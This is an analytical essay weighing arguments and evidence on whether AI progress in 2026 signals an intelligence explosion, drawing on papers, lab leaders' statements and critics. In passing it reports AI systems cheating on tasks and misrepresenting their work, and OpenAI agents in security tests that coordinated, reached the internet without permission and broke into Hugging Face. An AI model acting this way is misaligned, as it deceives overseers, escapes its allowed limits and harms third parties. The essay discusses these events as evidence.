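# Are today's AI systems early evidence of an intelligence explosion? What AI discoveries and forecasts show

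## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as evidence of one

In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research or do it faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in the 1960s. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an explosion with the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". The dispute is over whether today's systems show the start of an explosion or more of the same steady progress.

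AI could speed up its own development through better chips or better software. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on this version because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

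### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. From that definition he reached the explosion in a single sentence. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it outdoes them.
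3. So it can design a better machine than they can.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, and can repeat the step.
5. No design step is much harder than the last, relative to what the designer has gained in ability.
6. Therefore machines improve at a growing pace and leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's text only implies the repetition. The passage does not mention the assumption about difficulty at all, though the argument depends on it at least as much.

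The other half rests on the claim that the machine surpasses people at designing machines. This is true by definition of Good's imagined machine, which surpasses people at everything. Real systems are strong at some things and weak at others, so it is an open empirical question whether their strengths include the ones AI research needs. Besides intellectual ability, a designer needs experiments, chips to run them on, and time.

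An invented example shows why difficulty matters so much. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months, and each machine works one and a half times as fast as its predecessor. If every redesign needs the same amount of work, the next two take eight months and then a little over five. If each needs one and a half times as much work as the last, every redesign takes twelve months. If the work doubles each time, the next two take sixteen months and then twenty-one, so there is no explosion even though each machine is cleverer than the one before. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which compares growth in research labour with the growing difficulty of new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

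Good came nearest to defending the difficulty premise in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because having children was an easier way to make a human brain. Good thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no calculation. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His argument is conditional and contains no dates, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it, but the argument also doesn't help determine whether an explosion is near.

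Good's argument also does not cover the present, because it begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone. Before that, he expected an interim period in which people and machines, working in very close partnership, would perform the best intellectual feats. Anyone building on his argument today therefore has to show that partial help with AI research can start the loop, or that such help will soon become full automation.

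### Loop, explosion and singularity

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better successors, which in turn help to build better ones. The term doesn't imply any particular speed, though usage varies. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), some definitions are so broad that nearly any technology in history would qualify, while Favaro and Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic, reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it broadly, to cover work that people still mostly do and gains that quickly fizzle out. An advantage of the broad sense is that it leaves open how fast the improvement happens.

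Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's model writes most of the code for its successor, and progress becomes a fifth faster as a result but then stays at that pace. Progress that would have taken five years would still take more than four. Chan and colleagues give a familiar example from hardware, where better chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers make better chips.

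If the one-off gain were tenfold, Ord points out, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Years of advance would fit into months, which satisfies the definition of an intelligence explosion. But the acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because the pace would stay level after the jump. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. That is reasonable if an explosion has to keep building, but a single large jump would leave governments and companies with just as little time to react.

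A self-sustaining acceleration can also be undramatic. If AI alone raised the yearly growth of some measure of capability from 10% to 11% and then to 12%, progress would be speeding up, but people could still follow it and plan for it. This would not be a singularity in the sense used in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had spoken earlier of a coming singularity in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress rather than the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential. In popular use, the word still means a point past which nobody can foresee the future.

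In mathematics, a singularity is growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. Ord illustrates it with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, digital researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the model would stop fitting the world first. Growth rates can also keep rising without producing a singularity. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, never reaches infinity in a finite time.

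Something can be a singularity in one sense and not the other. AI that climbed far past human ability and then levelled off at some physical limit would be a singularity in Vinge's sense, even though nothing became infinite. Ord describes a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on some kind of task until it makes none. Its average time between failures then becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%, and no one has to discard their model of the world.

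### Level, rate and acceleration

People debating current AI often mix up how capable systems are, how fast they are improving, and whether the improvement is speeding up. The table gives invented index scores for the best AI system in three imaginary worlds.

| Year | Steady world | Accelerating world | Slowing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 154 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 157 |
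| 3 | 130 | 137 | 159 |
| 4 | 140 | 156 | 160 |

The slowing world has the most capable systems in every year, so it would impress a visitor most, but its yearly gains shrink from 4 points to 1. The steady world sets a new record every year by gaining exactly 10 points. Gains grow only in the accelerating world, from 10 points to 12, 15 and 19. After two years that world is 2 points ahead of the steady one, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide.

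Growing gains are not enough to show an intelligence explosion, because AI has to be driving them. A company's gains may also grow because it doubled its chips or research staff. To separate these causes, we need an estimate of uplift, the factor by which access to AI raises the output or speed of a person or organisation.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale. In Ord's example, chess programs have gained Elo points (the standard rating) at a roughly constant rate. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential growth when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Claims of steady progress therefore need to state the scale, and the fair comparison is between an index and its own past values.

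Two measures come up often in this debate: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's version of it, the AECI. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI by combining a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. Benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them, so the combined score allows comparisons across a longer period than any one benchmark covers. Neither index has a natural unit, so ten points do not correspond to any fixed amount of research or labour.

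The time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, does have a unit, which is the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. Ord compares the horizon to an average time between failures and points out that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the routine professional computer work in METR's tests but might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples. The tests contain no task longer than sixteen hours, so METR cannot use them to estimate horizons beyond that.

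Both measures are therefore imperfect guides to general capability, meaning ability across many kinds of task, including vague ones. Many benchmarks depend on an automatic checker, a program that scores or verifies answers without human judgement. Where a checker exists, a system can also use narrow search, which means generating many candidate answers to one well-defined problem and keeping those that score best. Developers use automatic checkers in training too, rewarding a model for answers that pass. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that this training has produced real gains in coding and mathematics, but argues that these gains do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

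### When a result is evidence

A result supports "an explosion is starting" only if it is likelier under that hypothesis than under "fast, steady progress". The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies whatever odds a person held beforehand:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if an explosion is starting ÷ probability of the result if progress is fast and steady)

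Good argued for the same rule in his 1965 paper. He held that a rational person should consider both prior probabilities and likelihoods in every practical inference, and he called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence".

For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that an explosion has started and an 80% chance that progress is fast but steady, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A result 1.2 times as likely under an explosion as under steady progress moves the odds to 1.2 to 4, or 23%. A result four times as likely moves them to 4 to 4, or 50%. A result that is equally likely either way leaves the estimate at 20%, however astonishing it is, and one that is half as likely under an explosion lowers it to 11%.

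Small pieces of evidence can add up. Eight independent results, each 1.2 times as likely if an explosion is happening than if it isn't, together count for slightly more than one result that is four times as likely. But the results must be independent. Ten benchmark records that one new model sets in one week are close to a single result.

By this test a new record is weak evidence, because records also fall regularly when progress is fast and steady. Several of the "symptoms" that Vinge expected as the singularity approached are weak evidence for the same reason. Ordinary technical progress would produce both the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the faster spread of ideas that he named. He offered a better test when he predicted that, if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the complexity of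 design work. Such a levelling-off would have been strong evidence against him, but continued improvement fits steady progress just as well.

Stronger evidence would be general capability growing faster than its earlier trend while chips and research staff grew no faster than before and AI did a larger share of the research. If companies handed most of their research to AI and capability kept rising at the old rate, that would be evidence against an explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect similar data, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. They admit that nobody has yet defined "intelligence explosion" by a precise, measurable threshold.

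Even a clear rise in the growth rate could be either a one-off speed-up from AI tools or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The two look the same at first, and a short series of scores cannot separate them. Ord's mathematics also implies that, without strong assumptions about the form that growth takes, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He would count an estimate of returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how those returns are changing and at the "generation time", which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Training a new model can take months, and if that period cannot shrink much, it limits how fast the gains can compound. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

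## The case that an intelligence explosion is starting or close

In 2026, several heads of AI companies said that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Chan and colleagues argue more cautiously that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and that today's systems are probably approaching the point where that would happen but have not reached it. Someone can accept this argument and still think that nothing unusual has happened yet.

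### Claims that the process has begun

The most definite claim comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is "starting to happen" across the industry, but he does not claim that years of progress now fit into months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposes speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", so he evidently thinks the full version has not arrived.

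His position had moved during the year. In January, in passages that Lockwood collected in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and a feedback loop that might be one or two years away from the point where AI autonomously builds its successor. In June his company, Anthropic, warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. Scientific American quoted the company as saying "We are not there yet". A smooth increase is compatible with fast, steady progress, whereas "drastically faster" means acceleration, which measurements could contradict.

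Other leaders made grander but vaguer claims, several of which Axios collected in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk said much the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Even a small speed-up from coding tools would meet that definition, which is far weaker than Vinge's, in which people have to discard their models of the world. Axios also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

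Axios treats a reshuffle at Google as the clearest institutional evidence that something extraordinary is approaching. Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind to focus on artificial general intelligence, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. These moves are good evidence of what well-informed people expect, but much weaker evidence that AI progress is already accelerating, because automating research would be an attractive business even if progress stayed steady.

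In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development. Outsiders cannot check the internal results. His explanation of past progress also doesn't fit well with an explosion driven by software alone. He mainly credits growing computing power, and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers made while scaling up. If he is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips might also discover new algorithms more slowly. Pachocki does expect AI to improve hardware as well, but that takes longer.

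According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, and does not run an AI lab, holds the view that an intelligence explosion is starting or close. In November 2026 he discussed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. He concluded that progress had already roughly doubled in speed and that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

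A doubling means two years of progress in one, which is a large acceleration but not yet years of progress in months. It could also be a one-off gain from better tools. To get from the doubling to an explosion, Mowshowitz relies on METR having found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

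### The conditional argument

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark, and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion. Chan and colleagues wrote "could", and Olson later notes that they consider an explosion far from certain.

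The argument begins with AI taking over a growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate this work before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's and have a strong competitive reason to automate them.

People who make this case cite a few direct demonstrations besides the companies' own figures. AI systems working autonomously have found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety than human experts did. In some situations, AI systems are also better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the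 main conference.

Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They still think companies are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, partly because a tentative extrapolation suggests that AI will complete months-long projects by mid-2028.

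How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on whether it automates most of the work or all of it. Suppose AI does half the work of a project instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project takes half as long. If AI does 90% of the work, the project takes a tenth as long, and at 99% it takes a hundredth. The last few steps therefore limit the speed-up, and a company that has automated most of its research may still be limited by how fast its people work.

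### A workforce of millions

Once AI systems can do research at an expert's level, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be by counting tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces. They put the capacity of OpenAI's chips at about 10^13 tokens a day. For a day of research they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

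10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

or about 20 million. Because the token count for a day's research is so uncertain, the authors allow for an error of roughly ten times in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. That could easily be wrong, since companies often get better answers by letting a model work for longer. The benchmark figure measures how much existing models wrote in the time allowed, and an expert-level system might need to write far more to do a good day's research. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including whatever now serves customers.

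Still, the AI workforce would outnumber the human staff even after large corrections to the estimate. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the workforce would shrink from 20 million to 200,000. If the company then reserved nine-tenths of its capacity for customers, 20,000 would remain, four times a human staff of 5,000. So the figure of 20 million is unreliable, but given expert-level systems, the claim that the workforce would be much larger than today's is fairly safe.

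It is harder to estimate how much research such a workforce would produce. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, and that some valuable work is hard to divide among many people. The researchers' quality could also matter more than their number. Tom Davidson, a co-author, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. Even a few thousand copies of researchers of that calibre would be an enormous change, if companies could make them, but millions of AI systems that matched only the average researcher might not replace the few dozen at the top.

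One argument that labour matters is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so a much larger or faster workforce could speed it up substantially. The two cases are not fully symmetrical, because a company with a tenth of the researchers would have idle chips, while one with ten times as many would have researchers waiting for the same chips to run their experiments.

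### From better successors to an explosion

A huge workforce would give a large speed-up, but an explosion also needs the workforce to keep growing or improving through its own efforts. Better software can do this by reducing the computing power each copy of an AI system needs, so that the same chips support more copies, or by making each copy more capable. Chan and colleagues write that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains alone would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

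They base this on evidence that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A hundredfold gain takes about two years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one. But some of the fall came from better hardware, so software alone would take longer.

The paper then considers four frictions that could stop the loop from compounding. The first is diminishing returns, because researchers use up the easy ideas. The paper cites published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, whose central values are above 1 but have wide margins of error. If r stayed at those values and nothing else got in the way, the paper calculates that progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. A year's worth of advances at today's pace would then take about five weeks, which would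 plainly be an intelligence explosion.

Compute is a more serious problem for the argument. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and the benefits of the best ideas may appear only in large experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large systems, and they might learn to do so more reliably.

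Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by training models on their own attempts, graded by automatic checkers. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology less, because experiments have to wait for living cells to grow or react.

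The paper's argument is weaker on tasks that resist automation. The paper cites a theoretical model in which an explosion can happen despite such tasks if automation advances fast enough. But that model includes automated hardware research as well as software research, while the paper's own argument assumes a roughly fixed stock of chips. The paper also has no data on which tasks will prove hard to automate.

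The remaining delays come from slow processes, most importantly training runs, which can take three months or more. Companies might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation. Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence on how far these approaches could go.

They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. They defend this well as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish that an explosion is likely. One friction could be enough to stop the loop, and they have favourable numerical estimates for only one of the four. Their statement about the present comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to that analysis, the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but the gains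 from newer systems are probably getting close to it.

The paper argues that even an uncertain prospect of an explosion deserves urgent attention because of what one could do. Society might not keep up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Humans could also lose control of AI systems. As people do less of the research, they have less opportunity and expertise to notice problems, and a system with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors. The paper cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated, reached the internet without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Finally, an explosion could erode the checks on power. A state might turn a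 modest military lead into a decisive one, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep control.

### Who gains from the claim

Many people who say an intelligence explosion has begun lead companies that sell AI. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when it issued its warnings, and investors will pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself. After the June statement, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported two scathing responses. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused it of talking up a pause it did not intend to take, and called this "cost-free" rhetoric before a share sale.

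The usual reply is that several of these leaders are asking for a slowdown, which would be odd if they only wanted to sell more AI. Amodei wants the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed within days, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

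This reply has some force, but a slowdown can also benefit the leading company. Hindustan Times suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, but judges that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. The request is also milder than it first sounds, because Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call for pacing but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

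Actions that cost money would be more convincing, and there has been at least one. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. The pause is good evidence that the company worries about controlling its agents, but much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, because agents can escape their test environments whether or not progress is accelerating.

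Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a more careful version of the objection. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale and each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf is arguing against industry self-regulation, and that argument holds even if Amodei is right about the speed of progress. On the question of how fast AI is progressing, a motive to exaggerate is a reason to give less weight to a leader's word, particularly when it rests on private results, but not to reject an argument that outsiders can check.

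Chan and colleagues' argument is easier to check, and most of the 22 have no obvious commercial stake in it. Twelve list a university and no AI company, and six work at other organisations, mostly policy and research institutes. Four list Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, and Stan adds that Dawn Song, who lists only Berkeley, is also a vice president at Meta. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity. Hinton's and Bengio's support therefore cannot be attributed to a sales campaign, though they signed only the conditional claim, not the claim that an explosion has begun.

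Even independent authors, however, rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues depend heavily on figures that Anthropic published about itself to estimate the share of research that AI already does. Mowshowitz has no AI company to promote and would like to see the laboratories stopped, but his case also rests largely on what happens inside Anthropic. METR's investigators saw much of that data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Readers of the public version must therefore take much of METR's judgement on trust.

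## The case that no explosion is under way

Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun accept that AI is improving quickly and that it helps its own developers. Some argue that this feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. Others argue that AI's most impressive recent successes, especially in mathematics, are the wrong kind of evidence, because they come from searching for answers that a program can check. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. For example, AI might turn out to be excellent at open-ended research, but each improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

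People can doubt that an intelligence explosion is under way without calling one impossible. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton told machine-learning researchers that "normal technology" is the right way to think about AI's effects until some discontinuity arrives. He gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a discontinuity.

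### A loop too weak to run away

The fullest statement of this view is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published in September 2026. He divides self-improvement into five types. In type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 give AI increasing autonomy but with diminishing returns, and only type 5 is a runaway loop. Naam sees real progress on types 1 and 2, since AI helps researchers, and powerful models already train smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence of type 3.

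Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but he rejects the assumption that full automation would be enough for an explosion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and he doubts that it can become that strong without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam has long held a version of this view. Hertling (2014) responded to two of his posts on the subject in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, and compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. Researchers have far more data now, but the answer still depends on a few uncertain numbers. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

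### Research tasks inside the laboratories

Naam's most direct evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models finished real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the length of task they finish 80% of the time, was roughly fifteen minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's figure was about the same as the average for the period. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours. Naam estimates horizons of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra, using a rule of thumb that converts ECI scores into horizons.

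In a July post, METR (2026) gave one reason for such a gap, warning that benchmark problems often do not resemble research at the leading companies. Agents might solve textbook problems well and still fail to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

To run a whole project alone, an AI system has to complete many short tasks in a row. If a day's work consists of 32 fifteen-minute steps, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and one failure ruins the day, the chance of success is 0.8^32, or less than one in a thousand. If the system catches every failure and can try once more with the same odds, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole day succeeds 27% of the time. With a third try, the day succeeds 77% of the time. A modest gain in catching errors could therefore let AI systems complete much longer tasks.

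In November, Naam added new figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, so it had expected some gap, but a smaller one.

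A constant gap between the horizon on benchmarks and the horizon on real tasks would only delay automation. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, so if the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in twenty months. The growth rate therefore matters more than the size of the gap. Naam says OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and that the gap is widening. If that continues, forecasts of full automation within a year or two are badly wrong.

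Five months is a short period, though, and OpenAI's set of tasks is not fixed. If researchers give better models harder and vaguer jobs, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models improve. METR's benchmark keeps the same tasks, but they are tidier than real work. A company could settle much of this by running each new model on the same sample of old research requests. If the 80% horizon on that sample rose from minutes to days within a year, Naam's argument from short tasks would fail.

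The short horizons are also a poor measure of how much AI is helping today. A researcher who has to step in for five minutes on a two-hour task still saves most of the two hours. Naam notes that, in Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. That is compatible with a large speed-up, as long as people remain available to correct the work.

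### Diminishing returns

Naam next argues that large increases in AI activity produce much smaller increases in useful work. In the starkest example, from his October follow-up *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

This comparison is good evidence against using token counts to measure research, but weaker evidence about how strong the loop is. Experiments need chips, so their number can stay nearly flat however much analysis AI does beforehand. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments, and a count of experiments would not show whether the average one became more valuable.

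How steeply returns diminish makes an enormous difference. In many cases output grows as a power of the input:

output ∝ input^a, so doubling the output takes 2^(1/a) times the input

When a is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are even worse over a long enough range, because each tenfold increase in input adds only a fixed amount of output. Naam reports that training improves a model's text prediction according to power laws, while the gains from letting a model think for longer often look roughly logarithmic.

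Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, because a successful loop also increases the input. r measures the balance between the two. Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's guest posts, reports in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this balance. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and they also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

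Such measurements come from the methods companies use now. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a capable enough system might find new architectures and so escape the diminishing returns of the old ones. Its author expects something like this in the coming decade, but expects it to come at first from researchers and AI agents working together.

Naam agrees that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which were introduced in 2024 and think at length before answering, could change the outlook. But he thinks AI agents are much better at searching through known options than at forming new concepts. His case would be much weaker if AI systems came up with the central idea for the next such breakthrough and progress then became cheaper.

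### Friction and the coordination of many agents

In March 2026, before Naam's posts, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, drawing on his experience of building language models. He argues that recursive self-improvement can end in an explosion only if models can keep improving themselves, each round brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

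Lambert attributes part of the friction to a "complexity brake", an idea he borrows from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Another part is organisational, because experiments at the largest scale use billions of dollars' worth of computing and Lambert expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets it. He does not consider this a large obstacle, but he thinks better models will never remove it.

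Lambert considers coordination the biggest problem. One researcher can gain a lot by running three or four agents at once, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same limit. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that steps which must happen in sequence limit the gain from parallel workers. Unautomated steps limit the gain from automation in the same way. Running more copies of one model also brings less than a proportional gain, because the copies tend to propose similar solutions.

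A small experiment illustrates how extra agents can do harm. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game that researchers from NTT Research and Harvard had agents play, in which each agent sees part of a national flag. The agents exchange guesses until at least 85% of them agree on the country for three rounds in a row. Groups of about sixteen did best. Smaller groups gathered too little evidence, and larger ones split into rival camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Research is very different from guessing flags, so the figure of sixteen applies only to this game, but research teams can also split into camps.

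Naam's October post extends the argument to the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine. He says their model assumes that, for a given level of software, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helped solve many problems sooner but helped much less with solving harder ones. In the clearest results for large teams, the returns to adding agents were logarithmic or flatter. He argues that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

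Those experiments measure something different from the number in Chan and colleagues' model. A score on one set of problems can level off because the remaining problems are too hard for the AI being tested, whereas a research programme contains thousands of separate questions that agents can divide among themselves. Progress in AI may depend more on answering many small questions than on solving a few very hard ones. If the hard ones matter most, Naam's argument is stronger. His evidence is also about copies of today's models, while Chan and colleagues describe copies of a future system that matches human experts.

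Events since March have weakened part of Lambert's case. In the Hugging Face attack in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another. Earlier attempts to get agents to work together relied on hierarchies that people designed. The article suggests that adding agents could become a new way to turn computing power into better results, at least up to a point.

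Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, expected that people would need to organise groups of agents much as they would build a company. He writes in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, that he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

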